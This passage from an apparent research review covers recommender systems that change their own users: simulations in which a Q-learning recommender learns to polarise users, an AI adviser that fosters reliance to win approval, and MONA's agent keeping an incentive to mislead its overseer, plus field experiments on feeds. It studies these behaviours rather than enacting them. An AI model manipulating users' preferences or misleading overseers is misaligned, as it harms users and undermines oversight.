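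In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In these runs, its estimates of the value of cooperating and defecting stayed close together, at about −0.07. When an agent defects at random after cooperating, it earns 1/2, and its estimate for defecting goes up. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, until the estimate has fallen again.

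The effect was less common than three runs in five suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 ended in cooperation. Krueger and colleagues also had to give the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection, which set its first estimate for defecting at −1/2, and start every game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation began, it persisted, even in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. The experiment shows that an algorithm whose formula ignores the future can still end up acting for the future, but not how often this would happen in practice.

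Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, uses these results to distinguish two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is whatever stretch of activity engineers decide to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch over which training puts pressure on the system to do well. In the Q-learning runs, the intuitive episode was a single step, but some agents still learned to give up reward in one step to get more in the next.

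Carlsmith's other example is the language model, which is trained to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual architecture also gives it an incentive to do computation now that will help with later tokens. He warns against assuming that an episode ends where its name suggests, although he thinks outer loops may often exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He also says he is somewhat confused about why simple algorithms like REINFORCE defect. He wonders whether an agent that doesn't know which row it is in, and does better than it expected, might strengthen whatever habits led it to that row.

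In the game above, the answer is mostly no. With a fixed probability of cooperating, the agent's current action is statistically independent of its previous one, so being in the good row raises the reward for both actions equally. The link appears only when the probability changes over time and something, such as a running average or an outer loop, compares the periods.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop scores the learner.

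In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates now improves the next payoff in its current copy of the game. With swapping, a different learner receives that payoff. PBT compares learners with one another, so a learner that lowers its own payoff by 1/2 to help a rival is less likely to survive the next round of copying.

Swapping reduced undesirable behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of training without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of 1, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Swapping also worked for Q-learning, where no run ended up cooperating most of the time. The method assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which is easy to guarantee in a simulation. On a real platform, the copies would have to be groups of users, and people in different groups talk to each other and share links.

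### The simulated news site

The third experiment is closer to the subject of the earlier sections. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a *loyalty*, which determines how often such users visit, and a list of ten *interests*, one for each type of article. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a visitor, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
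2. The recommender, a small neural network that is told the visitor's type, chooses an article for the top position.
3. The visitor clicks on one article, chosen at random according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in the top article rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales the whole list so that its overall length stays at 1.

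The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, and the change in interests produces concept shift. If a type of user has an interest of 0.6 in the articles it gets, each visit adds 0.018 to its loyalty. After about 56 such visits, it appears roughly 2.7 times as often as a type that started with the same loyalty and whose loyalty hasn't changed. More frequent visits then raise its loyalty faster. In most runs, a single type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

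Training rewards the recommender for predicting which article the visitor clicks, and the visitor always clicks exactly one. So this setup excludes any gain from users who click more and isolates the gain from users who are more predictable, which was the mechanism in Russell's argument.

Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners trained with population-based training (PBT) to 20 trained without it, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every 10 steps, PBT's outer loop ranked the learners by accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best, without changing any settings. All 20 copies of the site began with the same users and then diverged.

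PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. To check whether this was just a by-product of better recommenders, Krueger and colleagues plotted shift against accuracy. PBT caused less shift than ordinary training at low accuracy and more only above 60% accuracy, which they take to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* warns more generally that stronger policies may induce larger shifts.

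Accuracy is partly a result of the drift, since a site that has only one type of user left is easier to predict. Two recommenders with the same accuracy may therefore have reached it through different mixtures of skill and drift, at different times in the run. This is compatible with Krueger and colleagues' reading, but it makes it hard to say from a comparison at equal accuracy how much of the extra shift came from the revealed incentive.

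The numbers also seem inconsistent. According to the appendix, a user's chance of clicking on each type of article is proportional to e raised to their interest in it, and the ten interests form a vector of length 1. Under these formulas, even the most predictable user would click on their favourite type of article only about 24% of the time, so no recommender could be 60% accurate for long. The code presumably scaled the interests in some way that the appendix doesn't mention.

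Krueger and colleagues stress that users drift in this environment by construction, because its rules make interest rise with exposure. Recommenders trained without PBT also shifted their users, so the experiment can show only that a change to the training method increases the speed or size of the drift. The effect held only if the types of user began with roughly equal shares of the audience and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that the outer loop has time to exploit the drift only if interests change smoothly. They describe the model as an extremely crude representation of reality.

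Here, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the speed or extent of the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site come to have different users. In the unit tests every copy runs the same game, but here the best recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in the next. Other researchers later reran the news model to test a different remedy, a training objective that leaves the effect on users out of the score.

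### Uses of the tests since 2020

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the two unit tests in 2025 or 2026, although several researchers have taken up the ideas behind them. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, an online post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, suggests running the prisoner's dilemma on large language models. A "consequence-blind" system doesn't act to influence its environment for later gain. Models trained only to predict text ought to be consequence-blind, but they might fail the test simply because they imitate the far-sighted people in their training data. The tests also evaluate learning algorithms, and a finished model has stopped learning. Someone would have to tell it the goal, and its answers might then depend on the wording. One reader thought the difficulty of telling imitation from the model's own tendencies was close to fatal for such experiments.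 Another suggestion in the discussion was to write the game in an invented language, too far from the training data for simple imitation to work.

Myopia has since become a deliberate safety measure. The training method in *MONA* (2025) scores each action on its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of where it will lead, and never on what actually happens later. Its central theorem is that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control future states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The 2020 tests suggest that safety also depends on how agents are selected. The theorem describes how one agent earns its reward, so it wouldn't cover engineers who train twenty such agents and keep the one with the best final outcomes.

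Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, names ADS as the direct predecessor of his model of an AI adviser. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant on it. The adviser is rewarded for the user's approval, and more reliant users give higher approval ratings. In his example, encouraging reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with a discount factor of 0.95. The total discounted gain is about 0.097 over fourteen later rounds and about 0.102 over fifteen. If reliance resets after every 15 rounds, the best policy is therefore always to give the most helpful answer, but if it resets after every 16, the adviser gains by building reliance first.

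Like context swapping, the reset works by ending the relationship before the learner can benefit from having influenced the user. But the reset requires returning the user to an earlier state, while swapping only requires moving the learner. A company can delete an assistant's memory of a conversation, but the user will remember it. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance return to a level above zero, and notes that a user who is already trusting can become heavily reliant within a single session.

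## A simulated recommender that learns to polarise its users

In tests by Krueger and colleagues, most myopic learners exploited changes they had caused in their own data (auto-induced distributional shift) only with an outer loop. A recommender trained on long-term reward has a direct incentive to exploit such changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (posted 2021, published 2023) used a diagram to locate this incentive, then ran a simulation to see whether a standard algorithm would act on it. The simulated recommender learned to make its users more partisan and then to serve them the partisan content they now clicked on more often. Kasirzadeh and Evans call changing a user's opinions or preferences to increase long-term engagement "user tampering".

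### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, whether or not the agent can observe it. An arrow into a circle or diamond means one thing can causally affect another, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate circle for each step.

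In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out what we can learn about incentives from such a drawing. One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts for a user. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the recommender to adapt to the user's interests without manipulating their opinions.

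Everitt and colleagues test whether the indirect route matters by considering what would happen if a post's effect on opinion could vary separately from its other effects. Suppose political posts make a user angry, apolitical posts leave the user calm, and the chances of a click are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 30% | 50% |
| Apolitical posts | 40% | 35% |

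Political posts are the better choice for the recommender because they make the user angry and get a click 50% of the time, compared with 40% for apolitical posts. If the user saw political posts but stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left them, the chance of a click would drop to 30%. Some of the value of political posts therefore comes from the anger they cause, so the recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinion.

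In the formal definition, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d, given what the agent knows when it decides. U is the total reward. U_X(d) is the reward if X responded as though the agent had chosen d while everything else followed the agent's actual choice. If political posts got clicks from 50% of calm and angry users alike, the two sides would be equal. The posts would still make the user angry, but only as a side effect.

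The definition uses "not equal" rather than "greater", so it also covers cases in which the change in opinion reduces the number of clicks the agent gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore also use the stricter idea of an *instrumental goal*, which requires the influence to raise the expected reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. "Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, although the actual numbers may not. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that it is present. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

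### From a recommendation to a later click

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a diagram of the ordinary Markov decision process. At step x the system has a record Sₓ of the user's past behaviour and makes a recommendation Aₓ, which leads to a new record Sₓ₊₁. Comparing the two records gives the reward Rₓ. This diagram leaves out the hidden interests that set Alice and Bob apart, so they add a circle, θₓ, for the user's interests at step x. One new arrow runs from the recommendation to the interests at the next step, and another from those interests to the next record.

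The designers want the recommender to earn its reward along paths such as

Aₓ → Sₓ₊₁ → Rₓ

where a good recommendation gets a click. The new arrows add another path:

Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

Here an article changes the user's interests, which changes whether the user clicks on the next article. The changed interests, θₓ₊₁, can affect only later rewards, so there is no path through them from the article to the current reward, Rₓ. Myopic training, which counts only Rₓ, therefore hides the incentive to change the user's interests.

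Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at one or more steps. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

They say that learnable tampering is almost universal among leading reinforcement-learning recommenders. The diagram supports only part of this claim. It shows that the necessary path exists in nearly any such system, but a recommender has an instrumental goal to tamper only if it can shift real users in a direction that gets more clicks. Whether it can depends on the users, and could differ by platform or topic.

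The definition of exploitation has a different problem, because it covers any way a recommender adjusts to its effects on users, even when it does so carefully. The patient recommender in section 2 held back clickbait because it would disillusion the user. If recommendations couldn't change preferences, the same training would have produced a recommender that always served clickbait. The patient recommender therefore exploits user tampering by this definition, even though it avoided changing the user until the last step.

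### Why it isn't reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had studied a related problem, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. In one example, an agent in a small grid world is supposed to collect diamonds, but it can step on tiles that change how much reward it gets for diamonds and rocks. A standard reinforcement-learning agent earns the most reward by making both valuable and collecting both. They mention Russell's hypothesis about social media, and say that algorithms are already tampering with their reward if they influence users' emotions to get more likes.

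Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. They argue that changes in the user alter the transition function, because the user is part of the environment, but leave the recommender's reward function the same. They therefore call this transition tampering.

Where the change shows up depends on how one models the person. In the dynamic-reward model from section 2, the reward is the person's own rating, so the same change in the person is a change in the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans's reason for insisting on the distinction is practical, because most known remedies for reward tampering rely on assumptions that don't hold for users. They go through four designs from the earlier work:

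- A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent judges its plans by its present reward function, but allows for the fact that it may be following a different one later.
- A *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses data from people to learn about it.
- A *counterfactual* agent optimises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.
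- A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function will always apply, so it has nothing to gain by changing it.

The first three designs assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change next. This can be reasonable when the reward function is a piece of code. In a recommender, the user's interests take the place of the reward function, and they affect the next click. The recommender has to learn that link to learn anything useful, so Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that these three designs can't be carried over to recommenders.

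The time-inconsistency-ignoring design doesn't need this assumption. For a recommender, this design means building a model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks the model predicts, as Everitt and colleagues had proposed. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the real user. But the design does need the reward function to have no direct effect on the world. The numbers stored in a model can meet this condition, but a real user's interests would not, so the design works only if the reward is based on a model instead of the real user.

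The model can go out of date, though. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a system that relies on the old model will keep showing them little of it. Fixing this requires some way to tell natural changes from induced ones, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as unsolved. (Later work on objectives that cut the causal path takes up the same idea.)

They suggest combining several models, each representing one group with an interest in the recommendations, such as users, content creators, or society at large. Every model except the one for users could be trained by reinforcement learning. This is only a sketch, and the rewards would need some care. If creators benefit when people click on their work, a long-horizon model representing them could also increase its reward by changing what users want.

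### Thirty recommendations to a simulated user

In the simulation, the recommender recommends 30 political articles to one user, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end is worth almost as much as one at the start. It observes only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on.

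Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it on five types of user, picking one at random for each round of 30. Each type starts with its own chance of clicking on an item from each source:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
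| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users change by a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, their chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random "polarisation factor", which is above 1 on average. Right-wing users respond in the same way to left-wing items. No user's chance of clicking on items from their own side can exceed 0.75. Centrist items and items from the user's own side have no effect, and the rule doesn't apply to centrist users.

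Polarising a user can increase total clicks. Someone who knew that a user was strongly left-wing could show them 30 left-wing items and expect 12 clicks. If each right-wing item multiplied the user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by exactly 1.1, a figure invented for this example, showing seven right-wing items first would raise that chance from 0.40 to the cap of 0.75. On average, the seven right-wing items would get 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing items after them would get 17.25, for a total of almost 18.

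Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time counting later rewards. They used a basic version, without the neural networks common in industry, because it provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee strictly requires the state to contain everything that affects what happens next, but here the state leaves out the user's hidden preferences. After training, they ran the policy for 10,000 rounds with each type of user.

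For most of the first quarter of a round, the recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which helped to reveal who they were. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it switched to left-wing items, which they were now more likely to click on. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It mostly showed centrists what they already preferred.

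Kasirzadeh and Evans take the centrist exception as further evidence that the recommender had learned the causal link between its actions and users' preferences. Their interpretation fits the results, but any good policy would leave centrists alone, because the rule makes it impossible to change their preferences.

They also tested the policy on four types of user that it had not encountered in training, two with more extreme preferences and two that they call "anti-centrist". The policy went through the same phases of profiling, polarising and serving. It must have been responding to patterns of clicks, since these types were new to it and it had no label for any user. But the new users' preferences hardened by the same rule as the old users', so the test shows that the policy transfers to new starting preferences, but not whether it would transfer to people who respond differently to opposing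 views.

### Similar reward without the plan

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with one that chose at random and with a simple baseline modelled on a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the highest reward. This baseline chose at random for the first ten items, then always showed the source with the highest click rate so far. Its total reward was similar to the trained recommender's.

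They think the result is more worrying because Q-learning could have learned a policy that earned about as much without deliberately polarising anyone. Instead, it learned the polarising policy every time they retrained it in this environment.

A sceptic could reply that if polarising users earns little more than a crude alternative, a company loses little by using the alternative. On a real platform, with noisier responses and far more items to choose from, the algorithm might also fail to find such a small advantage. And since Q-learning is designed to find the best policy, its finding this one mostly confirms that the environment rewards polarisation.

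The baseline is a poor standard for either argument because it polarises users too. On average, more than three of its ten random choices come from the side opposed to a left-wing or right-wing user, and only about 2% of these users would see no opposing item among the ten. With a factor of 1.1, the random phase would raise a strong left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing items from 0.40 to about 0.55 on average. The baseline then gets more clicks because of this shift.

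By the definition above, the baseline doesn't exploit user tampering, since it follows the same fixed procedure whether or not recommendations affect preferences. It still makes users more partisan. Measuring how much engagement the plan adds would require training a recommender in a world without influence, as in the definition, and then running it on users who can be influenced. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead compared their recommender with the random one and the baseline.

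### Where the polarisation rule comes from

The rule that opposing content hardens people's views comes mainly from a Twitter field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed self-identified Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from political figures and organisations on the other side.

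Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, whether or not they accepted it. For the 53 who correctly answered every question about the account's tweets, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues warn against concluding that opposing views polarise people in all settings. They couldn't identify the mechanism, and they note that seeing more political content might have produced the effect.

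The simulation hardens left-wing and right-wing users by the same rule, although the experiment found a clear effect only among Republicans. The experiment measured opinions on policy, while the simulation assumes that people start to click more on items from their own side. Participants who followed the account for the whole month could have seen about 720 messages, but the simulated users see at most 30 items. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they intended only an environment with an effect that a recommender could exploit, not a detailed model of polarisation.

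For a strong left-wing user whose leanings the recommender already knows, showing a right-wing item first loses 0.3 expected clicks. Each of the 29 remaining items then gains 0.4 expected clicks times the amount by which the factor exceeds 1, so the right-wing item increases total expected clicks only if the factor is above about 1.026. A shift of a fraction of a point in a policy opinion over a month doesn't show whether the factor for real people is above or below that threshold.

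Other experiments cast doubt on the direction of the effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* compares the Twitter result with a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards political opponents. Both findings may be right, because the Facebook treatment used news outlets and hostility is a different outcome from policy opinion. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that "boomerang effects", in which opposing arguments strengthen a person's original view, were scarce.

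If opposing content softens people's views instead, the strategy the simulated recommender learned would lose clicks, but a simpler recommender could still polarise them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models users who become less polarised when they see varied content. In one of its examples, a simple rule that shows people more of what already interests them drives the population to a stable, polarised state without any planning. Varied recommendations reduce polarisation but also engagement, because the model assumes that people engage only with content that matches their opinions. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the same rule would leave everyone's preferences unchanged, as long as it never showed anyone an item from the other side.

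### Users simulated by language models

Kasirzadeh and Evans call for simulations with more sources, longer sequences, deep Q-learning, and users whose preferences are more complex and also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Several recent simulations use language models instead of hand-written rules to simulate users.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models, giving each a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past interactions. The users' responses feed back into the recommender in a closed loop. The experiment compares traditional and generative recommenders, measuring how varied the recommended content is and how concentrated the recommender's internal codes for items are. The paper also describes SimTok, an earlier simulation of a short-video platform that identified demographic factors behind increasingly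 similar content.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) is closer to the political case. Its language-model agents each have a stance and a degree of stubbornness, and update their opinions after reading recommended posts. They see every recommended post and accept every recommended connection. The simulation covers only single-step interactions, and the agents don't remember earlier posts. A recommender could hardly use the profile, polarise and serve strategy on them, because that strategy depends on the effects of several items adding up.

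These simulations compare how different kinds of recommender affect users. They don't test whether a recommender trained on long-term engagement learns to change users because the change increases engagement, which is what Kasirzadeh and Evans tested. Repeating their experiment with language-model users, who could respond to opposing articles in their own words, would at least remove the need to write the hardening rule by hand.

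Simulating the users with language models would not remove the need to check the polarisation rule. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* acknowledges that how far such simulations reflect human behaviour is an open question. A reader can see and dispute the hand-written rule, but a language model's response to opposing views comes from its training. If its stated views harden, the cause might be the text it learned from, which may well include discussions of backfire effects.

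## What experiments on real platforms show

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users became more partisan because a hand-written rule made them respond that way. Experiments with real people need no such rule, but most of them measure something narrower than the strategy the simulated recommender learned. They bear on three claims:

- Feeds change behaviour, such as what people click on, whom they follow and how long they stay.
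- Feeds change attitudes or tastes, meaning what people believe or want.
- A recommender earns more engagement because it changed people's attitudes or tastes.

Suppose a video app shows someone more cooking videos, and they start watching ten minutes of cooking a day. Their behaviour has changed, but perhaps only because the videos are in front of them. If they also start looking for cooking videos on other apps, their taste has probably changed. Even then, the app gains from the new taste only if they now watch more in total than they would have with the old one. That gain could also be accidental, whereas the worry about long-horizon training is that the system learns to change people's tastes because doing so increases its reward.

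### Ratings, advertisements and watch time

Carroll and colleagues cite a 2013 laboratory study by Adomavicius and colleagues as evidence that recommenders influence preferences. The rating the system showed people acted as an anchor, pulling their own ratings towards it. This is only limited evidence that recommenders change tastes, since someone can adjust a rating towards a number on the screen without changing how much they like the item.

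The distinction doesn't affect the score of a system judged on how accurately it predicts ratings. Suppose someone would have given a film three stars, but the system displays a prediction of four and the person answers three and a half. The prediction error has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the system has no more information about the person. This is a small case of auto-induced distributional shift, because the system's own prediction changed the data it is scored on.

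In 2015, Hohnhold and colleagues reported a slower change at Google, where users learn to ignore advertisements. This is evidence about behaviour, and it shows how a change in users can affect a company's earnings, in this case for the worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page shows three ads and users click on each 2% of the time, so that 100 pages bring in 6 clicks. A fourth ad raises this to 8 at first. If users then learn to click on each ad only 1.4% of the time, the four ads bring in 5.6 clicks. A system that counted clicks over a few days would choose four ads, while one that counted them over a year would choose three.

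The long-horizon recommender that Chen and colleagues trained at YouTube increased watch time by less than one percent. This, too, is evidence about behaviour. Total watch time can't establish whether the gain came from finding topics that viewers already liked but had not come across, avoiding videos that disappoint people, or making viewers' tastes easier to serve.

The small gain does suggest that changed tastes contributed little during the test, and less than the whole gain if other sources of improvement added something. But it doesn't show how changed tastes affected viewing after the test ended, or whether the older recommender was already changing tastes, since that would affect the comparison group too. The same limits apply to the retention gains from Pinterest's system, described in section 1.

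### Switching the algorithm off

In 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments around the US presidential election. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, for a random group of users. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

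According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, liked, shared and commented less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarisation, polarisation on policy issues, knowledge of the news or voter turnout.

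Two companion experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced the amount of political news they saw but didn't significantly change polarisation. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight attitude measures changed measurably. One likely reason is that politics and news make up only a small part of what people see on Facebook, so even a large change to the feed may only slightly change the political information they get.

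Meta helped shape the research questions and methods. Michael Wagner, an academic who evaluated the collaboration, thought this had affected the researchers' overall independence, but he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

A finding of no measurable effect only rules out effects above a certain size, so all of these experiments could have missed smaller ones. Guess and colleagues reported that their experiment could detect changes in affective polarisation as small as about 0.032 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 51st percentile.

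The experiments also tested what happens when long-standing users lose the algorithm. Attitudes that an algorithm helped form may persist after it is gone.

### Switching the algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed and of switching them away from it. Users could choose between that feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

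Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement than those who stayed. Their answers to questions about policy and current events were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed. Affective polarisation and party identification did not change significantly.

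Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level, and political attitudes stayed about the same. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because three times as many participants started with the algorithm on as with it off.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Conservative posts made up 17% of it, compared with 15% of the chronological feed, while liberal posts made up about a third of both. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who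 had never switched. When long-time users of the algorithm turned it off, they kept following the same accounts, so much of its influence remained.

This may explain the null results at Meta. It also fits earlier experiments in which people deactivated Facebook and so also lost access to the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivation reduced political polarisation. But that experiment's polarisation index included how often people had seen news favourable to their own side, which measures exposure. The experiment's two measures of feelings towards the parties didn't change significantly.

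People chose their original feeds, so those on the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other background characteristics didn't explain the asymmetry, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

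A feed may affect a debate without measurably changing the average participant. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed consistently reduced segregation, roughly the extent to which a debate splits into separate camps, and increased engagement in about a third of the months. These estimates come from a counterfactual analysis instead of random assignment, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the X experiment. But they describe the structure of a whole debate, which surveys of individuals miss.

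The X experiment shows that a commercial feed changed both behaviour and attitudes, but not that X gained engagement because users became more conservative. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because the posts were more popular, though some of those posts were presumably popular because the algorithm had already shown them to many people.

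A feed can also have lasting effects without changing anyone's opinions. A recommendation can lead someone to follow an account, whose posts can then produce clicks for years. In the diagrams from section 4, this path runs through the list of followed accounts, which the platform can observe, instead of through the user's hidden interests. A long-horizon recommender might therefore learn to encourage follows long before it learned anything about opinions.

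### Changing the order of posts

Other researchers have changed what feeds contain instead of switching users between existing feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues hypothesise that feeds increase affective polarisation by showing people particular kinds of content. They used a browser extension and a language model to rerank X feeds according to whether posts expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party.

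After ten days, showing people fewer of these posts narrowed the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other one by 2.1 points. The gap is measured with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from credible sources of different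 political leanings.

On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by an average of about 0.6 points a year in the US, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. The effect on the index is smaller than the chronological-feed experiment at Meta could reliably detect, although the two experiments didn't use identical measures. This positive result may therefore be compatible with the null results at Meta.

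| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of algorithmic | About three months | No significant change |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | A third less like-minded content | Three months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | No significant change |
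| *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* | Fewer hostile posts | Ten days | Gap narrows by 2.1 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to six months | Gap narrows by 1.5 points |

The experiments that found an effect selected posts mainly for what they expressed, while the others ordered posts by date, selected them by source or changed the whole feed at once. This fits the hypothesis that particular kinds of content matter more than whether an algorithm ranks the feed. Researchers designed most of the rankings that had an effect to reduce hostility, and they designed the one that added news to make people better informed. None of these rankings was trained for engagement, so the experiments show that a ranking can change attitudes, but not whether one trained for engagement does.

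The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also has weaknesses. Three of its ten main outcomes changed significantly. If the outcomes were independent and the rankings had no effect, at least one of the ten tests would still come out significant about 40% of the time, though three would be unusual. The researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller.

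The alternatives reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's algorithm had already been maximising the time users spent there, any change should have reduced it. So a company can't assume that a less divisive feed will reduce engagement, and it looks less plausible that polarising users is the best way to keep them on X.

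However, this is weak evidence about the value of changed attitudes. The new posts may have been more interesting in themselves, and a change of 0.027 standard deviations in polarisation is probably too small to visibly affect time spent. People also reported slightly worse experiences of social media under the alternative rankings, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that added news made people less hostile to the other party but also less happy with their feeds.

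### What people click on and what they want

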